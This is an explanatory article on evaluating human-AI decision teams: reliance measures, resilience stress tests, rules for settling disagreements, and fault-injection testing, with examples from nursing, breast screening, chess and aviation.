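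It is reasonable to argue that the trade is worth making, because with the score nurses recognise about 124 more emergencies in the first row and seven or eight fewer in the second. If the only choice were between this desk and no model, most hospitals would choose the desk, and the average would have been an accurate guide to the total effect.

The second row still matters for three reasons. First, the 50 patients may have something in common, such as a drug that keeps the heart rate steady while they deteriorate, so the same group bears the loss every time. Second, the proportion of wrong scores can change. If a fault raised it from 5% to 30%, average accuracy would drop to 84.6%, and at 50% accuracy would be 79%, worse than with no model. The hospital can foresee this only if it has measured the two rows separately. Third, the hospital usually has other options. A different screen might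 keep most of the gain and reduce the loss, but nobody will look for one if the only reported figure is 91.6%.

The average of a Joint Activity Test can also make a model look worse than it is in normal use. A test that deliberately contains as many wrong scores as right ones would produce an average of 79% at this desk, which would suggest that the model does slight harm. To estimate performance in normal use, the tester has to weight each group's result by how often that group occurs on the wards.

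### Objections and replies

Nearly all the participants in the nurse study were students, and experienced nurses might trust their own reading of a patient more and the red bar less. Morey and colleagues reply that, across studies, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who benefits from AI help or who recovers from its mistakes. The university adds that the analysis took account of differences in clinical experience, and Rayo describes the students as a target population for such tools. These replies weaken the objection but don't settle it, because the twelve licensed nurses were under 3% of the sample, too few to show that professionals would react in the same way. A hospital would need to test its own staff to learn how they would react.

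The small number of cases is a more serious limitation. Rayo says that the 462 participants give the team high confidence, since most of the laboratory's earlier projects had 20 to 30. But all of their judgements, 4,620 if everyone finished, were about the same ten patients. Those ten had to cover emergencies and non-emergencies, with predictions from very good to very bad, so the results for the most misleading predictions must rest on only a few patients. Adding participants makes the estimate for those patients more precise but does not show whether other patients would produce the same effect. The direction of the result is believable, because the laboratory reports the same pattern in its other tests, but the 96% to 120% figure should not be applied to another hospital or another model. Morey and colleagues accept that no test before deployment can cover everything, which is one reason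 they warn against relying on patches for the failures that testing finds.

Such a test also contains far more bad advice than a working tool should produce. To keep this mixture from affecting the results, the method reports good, middling and poor AI performance separately. That works as long as people behave the same way whatever the mixture, and they may not. Someone who sees several absurd scores in one sitting may become suspicious, while a nurse whose tool has been right 19 times out of 20 may have stopped checking. The test could therefore understate the harm as well as overstate it.

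The error rates of real tools also vary more than the objection implies. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared three AI scores and three simple ones on 362,926 patient encounters. eCART, one of the AI scores, was clearly the best of the six, but NEWS, which a nurse can calculate without a computer, beat the other two AI scores. One of those two gave a median warning of one hour at its high-risk threshold, compared with eight hours for NEWS and 11 for eCART. A hospital can't assume that its model is wrong only 5% of the time and has to measure the error rate on its own patients.

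Results from working hospitals can be very different from laboratory results. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports a year-long study of an early-warning tool called CONCERN in 74 clinical units. The study covered 60,893 hospital encounters, about half of them with the tool, and the risk of death was 35.6% lower with it. This randomised trial measured outcomes in real patients, so it is much stronger evidence of whether a tool does good overall than ratings of ten old cases.

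The two findings are compatible, however. As at the invented desk, a large average benefit can coexist with harm to the patients for whom the tool is wrong, and a lower overall death rate does not show what happened to them. The tools also differ. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, CONCERN calculates its hourly scores from how often and when nurses check a patient, which makes their worry visible to the rest of the care team. CONCERN therefore passes on a nurse's judgement, whereas the tool in the Ohio State experiment competed with it, so the CONCERN result is a poor guide to what a competing score would do. There is still little evidence from live use of newer systems. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a 2026 review of systems that can carry out tasks with some independence, found 13 reports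 that met its criteria, of which two evaluated nurses and AI in live work.

Most evidence for the method comes from the people who invented it. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review by James McCarthy, a researcher at the company Sonalysts, adopts the laboratory's focus on team performance and calls its work promising but "not yet definitive". Similarly, the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) had concluded that methods for evaluating resilient human-AI teams needed more research and validation. Nobody has yet shown that performance on these plots predicts performance on a ward. Even without that evidence, there is reason to separate the results for right advice from those for wrong advice, because an average of the two can hide the difference between them.

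Morey and colleagues concede that their method is slow, expensive and demanding compared with automated tests of the algorithm alone. They are working on software and a step-by-step guide to make it easier, and they maintain that testing people and AI together is currently the only reliable way to predict what the combination will do. A trial like CONCERN's is another way to find out, but it exposes patients to the tool first. A modest joint test need not be prohibitively expensive. At the invented desk, 24 cases at five minutes each would take a nurse two hours, so 20 nurses would spend 40 hours in total. Choosing the cases and agreeing on the correct answers could easily take longer.

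## Testing what happens when the person and the AI disagree

If a nurse records her judgement before she sees a wrong score from the AI, the hospital can tell whether she gave up a correct answer or never had one. If she gave it up, the hospital should look at how the screen presents the score. If she never had it, changing the screen will not help much, and she needs better information or more training.

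### The three-step trial

In a three-step trial, the person judges a case alone, sees the AI's advice, and judges again. At the invented desk, the nurse reads a past patient's vital signs with the AI's score hidden and records whether she would call a doctor. She then sees the score and can change her answer. Psychologists have long used this design to study how people take advice from one another, and *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to AI advice.

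A simpler approach would be to count how often people's final answers match correct advice and depart from wrong advice. But that count includes every case in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. If the nurse was about to call the doctor and a high score agrees with her, the call reveals nothing about how much she relies on the score. Schemmer and colleagues therefore keep only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right. From these they calculate two ratios:

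- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases in which the person accepts the AI's correct answer, out of all those in which she was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in which the person keeps her correct answer, out of all those in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

A low RAIR indicates underreliance and a low RSR indicates overreliance. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. A person must be able to tell good advice from bad to score well on both.

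Suppose that the nurses at the desk judge 100 emergencies that the model misses and 100 that it flags correctly:

| | Recognised at first | Given up after the score | Gained after the score | Recognised at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model misses the emergency | 80 | 18 | 3 | 65 |
| Model flags the emergency | 80 | 0 | 13 | 93 |

In the first row, the nurses keep 62 of their 80 correct judgements, so RSR is 0.775. In the second, they correct 13 of their 20 initial errors, so RAIR is 0.65. The final results are the same 65% and 93% as in the previous section's example, but the tester can now see how the nurses reached them. Most of the harm comes from nurses who had recognised the emergency and then changed their minds.

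The three emergencies gained in the first row count towards neither ratio. The nurse's first answer and the model's answer were both wrong for those patients, and she corrected hers on a second look. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out because she was not choosing between her own answer and the AI's.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports a switch fraction, the share of all initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. At the desk, this is 31 out of 100. This figure is of little use on its own because it combines 13 changes that helped a patient with 18 that harmed one.

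The ratios can be based on very few cases. Although the second row covers 100 emergencies, RAIR is calculated from only the 20 that nurses got wrong at first. Even if those 20 are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.82. The tester also needs a separate pair of ratios for stable patients. Nurses at this desk must type a reason to override a high score but not a low one, so they may accept false alarms more readily than false reassurance.

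### Do explanations help?

A common proposal for improving both ratios is to have the AI explain its advice. Schemmer and colleagues tested this with 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The team chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. When participants saw only the AI's verdict, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%. When the display also highlighted the words behind the verdict, RAIR rose to 39%, while RSR was 69%, a drop small enough to be chance.

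Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlighting helped people accept good advice without simply making them follow the AI more often. That may be right, but the gain in RAIR was only just significant (p = 0.05). With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest fall in RSR.

Other results are less encouraging. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations that only highlighted features, but a lower RSR than no explanation at all. The sizes of both effects were very uncertain. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations improved people's use of the advice by two to four percentage points overall, but did not detectably change how often people overrode wrong advice (40.0% of trials without an explanation and 37.7% with one).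 On this evidence, explanations do more to help people accept correct advice than to help them reject wrong advice. A hospital that adds explanations to stay within mark (b), the limit on the harm from wrong scores, should test whether they reduce that harm.

### How the first judgement changes the result

Asking for a first judgement can itself change how people behave. At the invented desk, the nurse normally sees the score first, because it is at the top of the screen. The three-step trial hides it until she has answered, which turns an AI-first workflow into a human-first one during the test. People who answer first are less likely to follow an AI's errors (as noted in the first section), so the RSR of 0.775 may be higher than it would be on an ordinary shift. RAIR could be lower than on an ordinary shift if committing to an answer makes nurses reluctant to accept a correction.

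The hospital can address this by adding a group of nurses who see the score from the start and answer only once. If they also recognise 65 of the 100 emergencies that the model misses, giving a first answer made little difference. If they recognise only 55, that is the better estimate for the desk as it works now, and hiding the score until the nurse has entered her own view might improve results. Before adopting that change, the hospital should check that nurses still benefit from correct scores. The extra group cannot replace the three-step trial, because RSR and RAIR cannot be calculated without a first answer.

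### Measuring what survives wrong advice

RSR measures the proportion of initially correct judgements that survive, so it doesn't show how many were correct to begin with. If nurses on another desk recognised only 40 of the 100 emergencies at first and stuck with 31 of those judgements, their RSR would also be 0.775, even though most of the patients would go without help.

Liu's Resilience Stress Test deals with this by measuring accuracy directly, on the cases in which the AI's advice is wrong:

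- **B−** is the share that people get right before seeing the advice.
- **CP−** is the share that they get right after seeing it.
- **CP− minus B−** is the change that follows the advice.

The minus sign in the names stands for misleading advice. At the desk, B− is 0.80 and CP− is 0.65, a difference of −0.15. RSR is part of this calculation because CP− is the sum of the correct answers nurses keep and the wrong answers they correct: 0.80 × 0.775 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.62 + 0.03 = 0.65.

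B− can serve as the unaided baseline for mark (b) because it comes from the same nurses and patients. However, nurses who know a score is coming may put less effort into their first answer. Comparing them with a few nurses who never see a score would show whether this is happening.

One of Liu's reanalyses shows why B− matters. In a trip-planning study with 258 participants, final accuracy on wrong-advice cases ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task. Most of this variation came from the difficulty of the task rather than from differences in how vulnerable people were to bad advice. The accuracy of their first answers varied in much the same way, and accuracy fell by an average of only 1.6 percentage points after the advice.

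The measures above suit an AI that is usually right but sometimes wrong. Liu uses a chess study to illustrate a second form of the framework, for an AI that gets worse and stays worse. In both forms, Liu wants testers to also report performance when the AI's advice is correct.

### The art and dermatology studies

Liu applied the three measures to two studies with almost the same design. Each participant judged 24 images, and the AI was wrong on five of them. In an art study by Küper and Krämer, members of the public assigned pictures to art periods. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience whether skin lesions were benign or malignant. The dermatologists knew that the AI was about 80% accurate overall, but not which images it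 got wrong.

| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 244 | 223 |
| Right before wrong advice (B−) | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Right after wrong advice (CP−) | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Change, in percentage points | −17.2 | −7.1 |
| Average RSR | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Average RAIR | 0.31 | 0.10 |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy in both studies, by more than twice as much among the public as among the doctors. Küper and colleagues suggest that expertise, higher stakes and lower trust made the doctors more cautious. But the tasks also differed, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

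The doctors' caution led them to keep 1,245 wrong first answers after the AI gave correct advice. They gave up 82 correct first answers after wrong advice. With the AI's help, their overall accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 65%. The AI alone was right on 79% of the images, so underreliance was by far the larger problem on this task.

Two details of the study's design limit how far these numbers can be trusted. The doctors answered on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and the study counted answers near the middle as wrong. A doctor who moved from 62 to 58 on a malignant lesion would therefore count as having given up a correct answer. The study also picked the five wrong-advice images without regard to difficulty, and they turned out to be harder. Unaided, the doctors were right on 51% of them and on 67% of the other 19. The accuracy gap between the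 two groups of images was 27 points after the advice, but 16 of those points were already there before it.

The trade-off mentioned in the first section comes from the art study, where participants' final accuracy under wrong advice and under correct advice had a correlation of −0.42. The change in accuracy after wrong advice was more strongly correlated with accuracy under correct advice (−0.61), so the less people lost to wrong advice, the worse they tended to do with correct advice. People would show this pattern if they differed mainly in how readily they follow any advice, rather than in how well they judge it. The trade-off was weaker among the dermatologists. A hospital that chose nurses for the desk by their resistance to wrong scores could therefore end up with those who benefit least from correct ones.

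### Limits of the Resilience Stress Test

Liu's paper is a single-author preprint that reanalyses five existing datasets covering 1,074 people. Liu acknowledges inspecting those datasets while developing the method, so it is not surprising that the measures suit them. Nobody has yet run a prospective trial, in which the tester chooses the protected function, the type of AI failure and the main outcome before collecting new data. Without one, there is no evidence that a good test result predicts good performance at work.

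The measures are also too coarse to judge individuals from such short trials. With five wrong-advice cases, one lucky guess moves a person's CP− by 20 percentage points. Comparing groups of nurses or screen designs is more realistic. A hospital can still use B− and CP− now, because they are simple proportions whose meaning doesn't depend on whether the wider framework is valid.

### Who has the last word

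So far, the nurse has made the final decision. Other structures let the AI prevail, bring in a third reader, or take the more cautious of the two options, and the choice of structure can matter as much as the quality of the advice.

Suppose that the desk reviews 10,000 cases, of which 1,000 are emergencies, and that the model is right on 950 of these. Among the 9,000 stable patients, nurses judging alone would make 450 needless calls to a doctor and the model would make 900, including 150 about the same patients. After seeing the score, the nurses make 600. A senior nurse acting as third reader picks the right side in 80% of disagreements. All of these figures are invented:

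| Rule | Emergencies recognised, of 1,000 | Recognised among the 50 the model misses | Needless calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse decides after seeing the score | 916 | 33 | 600 |
| Model prevails | 950 | 0 | 900 |
| Third reader settles disagreements | 944 | 32 | 360 |
| Either one can trigger a call | 990 | 40 | 1,200 |

Following the model when it disagrees with the nurse finds more emergencies than following the nurse, but it leaves all 50 patients the model misses undetected. Only the cautious rule meets mark (b), but it doubles the number of needless calls. The third reader makes the fewest needless calls, but she has to review 1,280 cases, or about one in eight.

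Each rule needs its own test. **If the person prevails**, the tester measures RAIR, RSR and the effort an override takes. **If the AI prevails**, the final answers are the model's, so the tester checks whether staff comply and whether anyone can stop an obviously harmful order. **The cautious rule** needs a trial with a realistic number of doctors, because a needless call isn't cautious if it takes the doctor away from someone else who needs them.

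With **escalation**, unlike with a third reader, the nurse chooses which cases to pass on. The tester records whether she passes on the ones she would otherwise get wrong, how long she waits for an answer, and what she does when nobody picks up the phone. Testing **a third reader** requires a real one, because the 80% in the example is an assumption and breast screening shows how much depends on it.

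### Arbitration in breast screening

In the UK, two people normally read every screening mammogram, and an arbitration panel settles disagreements about whether to recall the woman for further tests. Some centres also send the panel cases in which both readers recommend a recall. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an AI made by Google replaces the second reader. They took past mammograms from 45,602 women and had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the 8,732 cases that needed it.

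The table compares the cautious rule, under which one reader is enough for a recall, with the result after arbitration:

| | Women with cancer recalled | Women without cancer recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers, either can recall | 55.7% | 8.7% |
| Two human readers, after arbitration | 48.0% | 3.5% |
| Human and AI, either can recall | 65.4% | 11.8% |
| Human and AI, after arbitration | 49.2% | 3.2% |

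The percentages for cancer look low because they include cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, some of which no reader could have seen at the time. Before arbitration, the human-AI pair recalled almost ten percentage points more of the women with cancer than the two human readers did. After arbitration, the difference was about one point, too small to distinguish from chance. But arbitration also spared roughly 3,900 women without cancer a recall.

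The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer, but not all of these cases were plain underreliance. Warren and colleagues could compare the area the AI had marked with the actual location of the cancer for 84 of the women, and for 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. The AI was right to flag these 36 women but for the wrong reason, and a careful reader who examined the marked area would have had good grounds to dismiss the flag. Each of these cases would still count under RAIR as a failure to accept correct advice, so a tester should record what the AI based its answer on wherever the display shows it.

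*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's own account of the research, calls for AI results that are easier to explain and that experts trust more. The evidence on explanations above only modestly supports this. A clearer explanation might have helped some of the 44 women whose only cancer the AI had located correctly, but it would probably have made the other 36 flags even easier to reject.

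The AI also created more disagreements. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, by 22% at the centre that arbitrates every recall, and by 53% overall. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% to 44%, because the AI halved the number of ordinary readings. This assumes that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, calculated a 60% rise in arbitrations and a 32% fall in reading time. These savings help only if the centre has enough senior staff to arbitrate, since not everyone who reads mammograms is qualified to.

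The arbitrators in this study knew that their decisions would not affect any patient, and several Google employees co-wrote the study. So results from live screening are a useful check. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI sent 1,345 women's mammograms to senior readers for an additional review. The readers recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. About 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine reading, so the readers could reject most flags quickly. The count of 11 excludes any cancers that the readers wrongly dismissed.

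The strongest evidence on patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and that AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and also supported their decisions. The trial is good evidence for that structure as a whole, but it can't show how much the rule for settling disagreements contributed.

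The outcome also depends on what the person settling the disagreement knows about its sources. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) showed second readers another reader's marks and let them make the final decision. The second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the marks came from an AI, compared with 13.6% when they did not know. The extra scrutiny did not make up for the AI's false alarms, and final accuracy was 81% with the AI as first reader and 85% with a radiologist. The second readers also dismissed 13 correct flags from the AI. A third reader in a test should therefore know exactly as much about where each reading came from as she will at work.

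The arbitrator who settles a disagreement between the person and the AI should be independent of both. In the Danish programme described in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the arbitrator could see both earlier decisions and might have made one of them. A test of such an arrangement should compare arbitrators reviewing their own earlier decision with arbitrators new to the case.

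### The Überlingen collision

A rule for disagreements works only if everyone follows the same one. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both carried TCAS, an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots how to avoid them. TCAS follows fixed rules and is not an AI in the modern sense, but the Tupolev's crew faced a similar disagreement, because a person and a machine gave them opposite instructions.

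When two aircraft with TCAS are about to collide, the systems coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. That night, a single controller in Zurich was handling two workstations, and he noticed the danger late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The controller's display did not show these instructions, and he repeated his own. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

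Either rule would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had applied it. If both had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. If both had followed the controller, the Tupolev would have descended and the Boeing would have stayed level, because the controller had given the Boeing no instruction. The German accident investigation bureau concluded in 2004 that the regulations and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise.

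That rule suits collision avoidance because there are only seconds to act and the machine has information the controller lacks. It would work poorly at the invented desk, where the nurse has up to 30 minutes and the model misses some emergencies that nurses recognise.

Escalation also failed that night. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the two aircraft converging and tried to warn Zurich, but maintenance work had disrupted the telephone lines. A test of escalation should therefore include trials in which the call does not get through.

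The tester has to stage the conflict with everyone taking part. Asking staff which rule they follow would not have exposed the problem at Überlingen, because each crew could have given a confident answer. At the desk, the software could page the duty doctor to one patient while the nurse sends the doctor to another. The tester records where the doctor goes, whether the nurse learns about the page, and how long they take to resolve the conflict. If some doctors follow the page and others follow the nurse, the hospital needs to settle the rule before it tests anything else.

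## Testing with degraded sensors and a deteriorating model

The tests in the previous two sections assume that the model is wrong at a steady rate and that the patient's readings are correct. In a working hospital, sensors come loose, networks stall, and a model can become less accurate as the patients and equipment change. So a tester also has to break the data or the model on purpose, at a known moment, and measure how well the desk protects patients afterward.

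### The faults to inject

The safest method is to replay recorded shifts through the desk's software and alter the data from a chosen minute. The unaltered recording gives the tester each patient's true condition, and no real patient is at risk. Eight faults cover most of what can go wrong:

| Fault | Example at the invented desk |
|---|---|
| Missing | No oxygen reading arrives from one bed |
| Delayed | Readings arrive 15 minutes late |
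| Frozen | The screen keeps repeating the last oxygen reading |
| Noisy | A loose sensor makes the reading jump up and down |
| Drifting | A sensor reads slightly higher every hour |
| Falsified | An intruder replaces true readings with plausible false ones |
| Contradictory | Two sensors give the same patient a pulse of 60 and of 120 |
| Deteriorating model | The readings are true, but more of the scores are wrong |

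A frozen reading is much harder to notice than a missing one, because it looks like one from a stable patient, while a missing reading leaves a gap on the screen. Drift has no obvious starting point, so the tester has to decide in advance how large an error counts as the start of the fault. Someone who knows which values the software would reject should create the falsified readings, because an intruder would avoid those values.

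The tester can simulate a deteriorating model without altering the software by showing the nurse more of the past patients whom the model scored wrongly, for example raising their share from 5% to 30%. The model's own mistakes work better than random scores, some of which would be so absurd that any nurse would reject them. As in the earlier tests, unaided nurses should judge the same patients.

### Who the fault reaches, and who is told

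The same fault can have very different effects depending on where it occurs. If the oxygen data freeze on the way to the model, the nurse still has live readings to correct a wrong score, but she loses them if the data freeze before reaching the desk. The tester should therefore record exactly where the fault enters the data's route.

It also matters whether anything warns the nurse. A fault with a warning is an announced fault, and one without is a silent failure. Each combination tests a different part of the decision structure:

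| | The fault affects only the AI | The fault also affects the nurse's data |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | Can she still do the job without the score? | Does the fallback work? |
| **Silent** | Does she check the score against the readings? | Can anyone away from the screen catch the error? |

Silent failures are the harder test because the nurse has to discover the problem before she can respond. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, staged such failures in a simulated air traffic control task. Over three half-hour sessions, 204 students had to prevent 30 conflicts between aircraft. For half of the students, the automation resolved conflicts by itself. For the others, it highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students decided which pairs needed action.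 Both versions missed the same six conflicts while the display still showed the automation as active.

The students who had only the highlighting resolved the missed conflicts faster, probably because they had been examining pairs of aircraft throughout, while the automation had been doing that for the others. This suggests that nurses at the invented desk who judge every case themselves will respond faster to a silent failure than nurses who only approve the model's orders. But the experiment probably overstates how well both groups would do in practice, since a system that misses one conflict in five gives people plenty of reason to keep checking.

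Griffiths and colleagues also paused the task every three minutes to ask students about their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the automation. Students caught fewer of the conflicts the automation missed when their workload or fatigue was above their own average, and more when their trust was above it. An earlier study by the same group had linked rising trust to slower responses. Accuracy and speed are different measures, but a hospital clearly can't use nurses' reported trust in the score to predict how they will cope when it fails.

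A better display can make some silent failures visible. *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation* (2026), a study of ships docking in confined waters, keeps the estimated danger separate from the quality of the data behind it. A low risk estimate based on poor data may be wrong, so it calls for caution. At the desk, a patient whose oxygen reading is 20 minutes old should show as "unknown" rather than "low risk". The docking study offers little evidence on how people respond to such a display, since its log covers only 16 events and two operators, both researchers. The operators accepted 14 of the system's recommendations and overrode two, with a mean response time of 4.83 seconds.

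### Raising the fault in steps

Graded injection shows how severe a fault the desk can withstand, while a test with one severe fault shows only that the desk can fail. The tester picks one property of the fault, such as the size of the sensor's error, and increases it in equal steps from zero to the worst plausible level. When performance drops sharply between two steps, the tester adds more steps between them to locate the breaking point. The Department of Defense guidebook lists two related methods, boundary testing and failure path testing, among its tools for planning tests.

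Suppose that the oxygen sensors at the desk read too high, which makes patients look healthier than they are. These invented figures show the share of emergencies that nurses recognise:

| Sensor reads too high by | 0 points | 2 points | 4 points | 6 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses without the score | 80% | 79% | 76% | 70% | 60% |
| Nurses with the score | 92% | 91% | 88% | 71% | 52% |

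Performance with the score breaks down when the sensor error is between 4 and 6 points. The hospital can use this range to decide how often to calibrate the sensors and at what error to switch the score off. The unaided nurses need to be tested with the same fault, because they depend on the same sensors. If the tester had compared every column with the 80% that unaided nurses achieve with accurate sensors, the score would have looked harmful at 6 points, when it still made no real difference.

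The tester should vary the order of the steps between nurses. If everyone started with the smallest error, they might learn to distrust the sensor before the large errors arrived. The tester should also run a separate trial of slow drift, in which the error grows within a single shift, because a nurse who would notice a jump of 6 points may not notice a change of one point an hour.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) tested how increasing image noise affects people and machines that depend on the same data. They distorted each of 1,200 photographs of objects and animals at four levels of noise. A total of 145 people and five image classifiers sorted the photographs into 16 categories, and a statistical model then combined one person's answer with one classifier's.

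| Noise level | 80 | 95 | 110 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined accuracy, using confidence and known errors | 93.3% | 90.6% | 85.0% | 74.8% |
| Combined accuracy, using only the two answers | 89.5% | 85.8% | 76.9% | 63.6% |

The noise rose by 15 units at each step, but combined accuracy in the upper row fell by 2.7 points, then 5.6, then 10.2. A tester who had stopped after the first step and assumed a steady decline would have expected about 85% accuracy at the highest noise level, ten points above the actual result.

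In the upper row, the statistical model also used how confident the person and the classifier were, and which categories each tended to confuse. This information added about four percentage points at the lowest noise level and 11 at the highest, so it matters more when the data are poor.

The participants never saw the classifiers' answers, so the figures describe what a good statistical rule can extract from two separate judgements. A nurse looking at a score might extract much less. The figures also depend on the person and the classifier having similar accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues found that mixed pairs outperformed both pairs of people and pairs of classifiers only when the difference in accuracy fell within a fairly narrow range. A fault that affects only the AI could push a pair that had worked well out of that range.

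Training on noisy images also improved the classifiers so much that some of them were more accurate than people at the highest noise levels. A tester should therefore find out which faults the developer used in training and include some that the developer did not. Otherwise, the results will be better than the hospital can expect from an unfamiliar fault.

### Timing the response

When a fault starts, the tester starts a clock and records three durations:

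- **Detection** lasts from the start of the fault until the nurse stops relying on the affected data.
- **Takeover** lasts from that moment until the fallback produces its first usable reading.
- **Recovery** lasts from the start of the fault until performance returns to a level fixed in advance and stays there.

Tests need to measure detection and takeover separately because people can notice a failure without being able to do anything about it. *Human control of AI systems* cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Rio–Paris flight 447 as cases in which operators could not work out what was wrong or how to fix it. If a nurse notices a frozen screen within a minute but then spends 20 minutes looking for a phone number, the problem is takeover, and a louder warning would not help her.

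Average detection times can mislead because they leave out people who never notice the fault. If six of ten nurses notice a freeze after an average of five minutes and the other four never do, the average describes only the six. The tester should first report the share who noticed within the limit, which is ten minutes under mark (d), and then how long they took. Griffiths and colleagues likewise measured separately how many missed conflicts each student resolved and how quickly.

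### Measuring how deep the loss is and how long it lasts

A desk that recovers in an hour may have missed one emergency in that time or ten. The second form of the Resilience Stress Test captures both the depth and the duration of such a loss. Liu divides the time after the fault into blocks and expresses performance in each block as a share of the baseline:

p = performance in the block ÷ performance before the fault

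If nurses recognised 90% of emergencies before a fault and 45% in the first hour after it, p is 0.5 for that hour. The loss in a block is 1 − p, or zero if performance is above the baseline. Two summary measures follow:

- **Deepest loss**, D = 1 − the lowest p.
- **Functional resilience**, FR = 1 − the average loss over all blocks.

D measures how bad the worst moment was, and FR also accounts for how long the trouble lasted. Suppose one desk has p values of 0.3, 1 and 1 over three hours, and another has 0.3 in all three. Both have a D of 0.7, but FR is about 0.77 for the desk that recovered and 0.3 for the one that didn't.

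Liu applied these measures to a chess experiment. *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment in detail. One hundred people who knew the rules of chess each solved 30 puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made their final move. Good suggestions were the moves a chess program ranked best, and bad ones were the moves it ranked seventh, which always led to positions the program rated as unfavourable. After each final move, the software told the player whether the move was advantageous.

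For half of the players, the AI gave good suggestions 80% of the time for the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time for the last ten. The other half had the bad AI first and the good one afterwards. Among the players whose AI got worse, the share of good final moves changed as follows:

| | Puzzles 11–20 | Puzzles 21–25 | Puzzles 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Good final moves | .696 | .208 | .328 |
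| p | 1 | .299 | .471 |
| Loss | 0 | .701 | .529 |

The lowest p is .208 ÷ .696 = .299, so D = .701. The average loss over the two blocks after the change is (.701 + .529) ÷ 2 = .615, so FR = .385, with a 95% confidence interval from .322 to .455. Right after the change, the players did about as badly as if they had played whatever the AI suggested. They improved by 12 percentage points in the last five puzzles, so they had begun to adapt.

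The fall could also have happened because the puzzles became harder at that point or the players grew tired. Liu checked this with the moves players chose before seeing the suggestion, which should also have become worse in either case. The change in those unaided moves did not differ detectably between players whose AI got worse and those whose AI improved (p-value = .670), but the two groups' final moves diverged sharply. This is good evidence that the suggestions caused the fall.

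### Reading the chess result

Only four of the 48 eligible players (8.3%) regained at least 90% of their own baseline in the last five puzzles. Liu excluded two players whose baseline was below 30%, because dividing by a small number makes p unstable. The baseline includes the help of a good AI, so some of the other 44 may have adapted and still fallen short. The average baseline was .696, so the average player would need about 63% good moves to regain 90% of it. If she can manage only 50% alone, she can't get there by ignoring the bad suggestions, however quickly she learns to.

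The same problem would arise at the invented desk. Nurses there recognise 91.6% of emergencies with the score and 80% without it. If the model failed and they immediately returned to their unaided performance, p would be 80 ÷ 91.6 = .87, and D would be .13. That loss matters for the patients, but it comes from losing a useful tool. A better model would make it larger, because the baseline would be higher. The tester should therefore also compare the results with unaided performance. A desk that falls to 50%, well below the unaided 80%, has lost more than the benefit of the AI and is worse off than if it had never had it. Chong and colleagues recorded the players' unaided moves, so the same comparison is possible for chess.

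The choice of baseline also changes FR. When Liu used all of the first 20 puzzles instead of puzzles 11–20, the baseline was lower and FR rose from .385 to .443, although the players' moves after the change were the same. A longer test would also have raised FR, to about .43 if the players had stayed at .328 for another ten puzzles. Comparing two designs by FR is therefore fair only if the baseline, the fault and the length of the test are the same.

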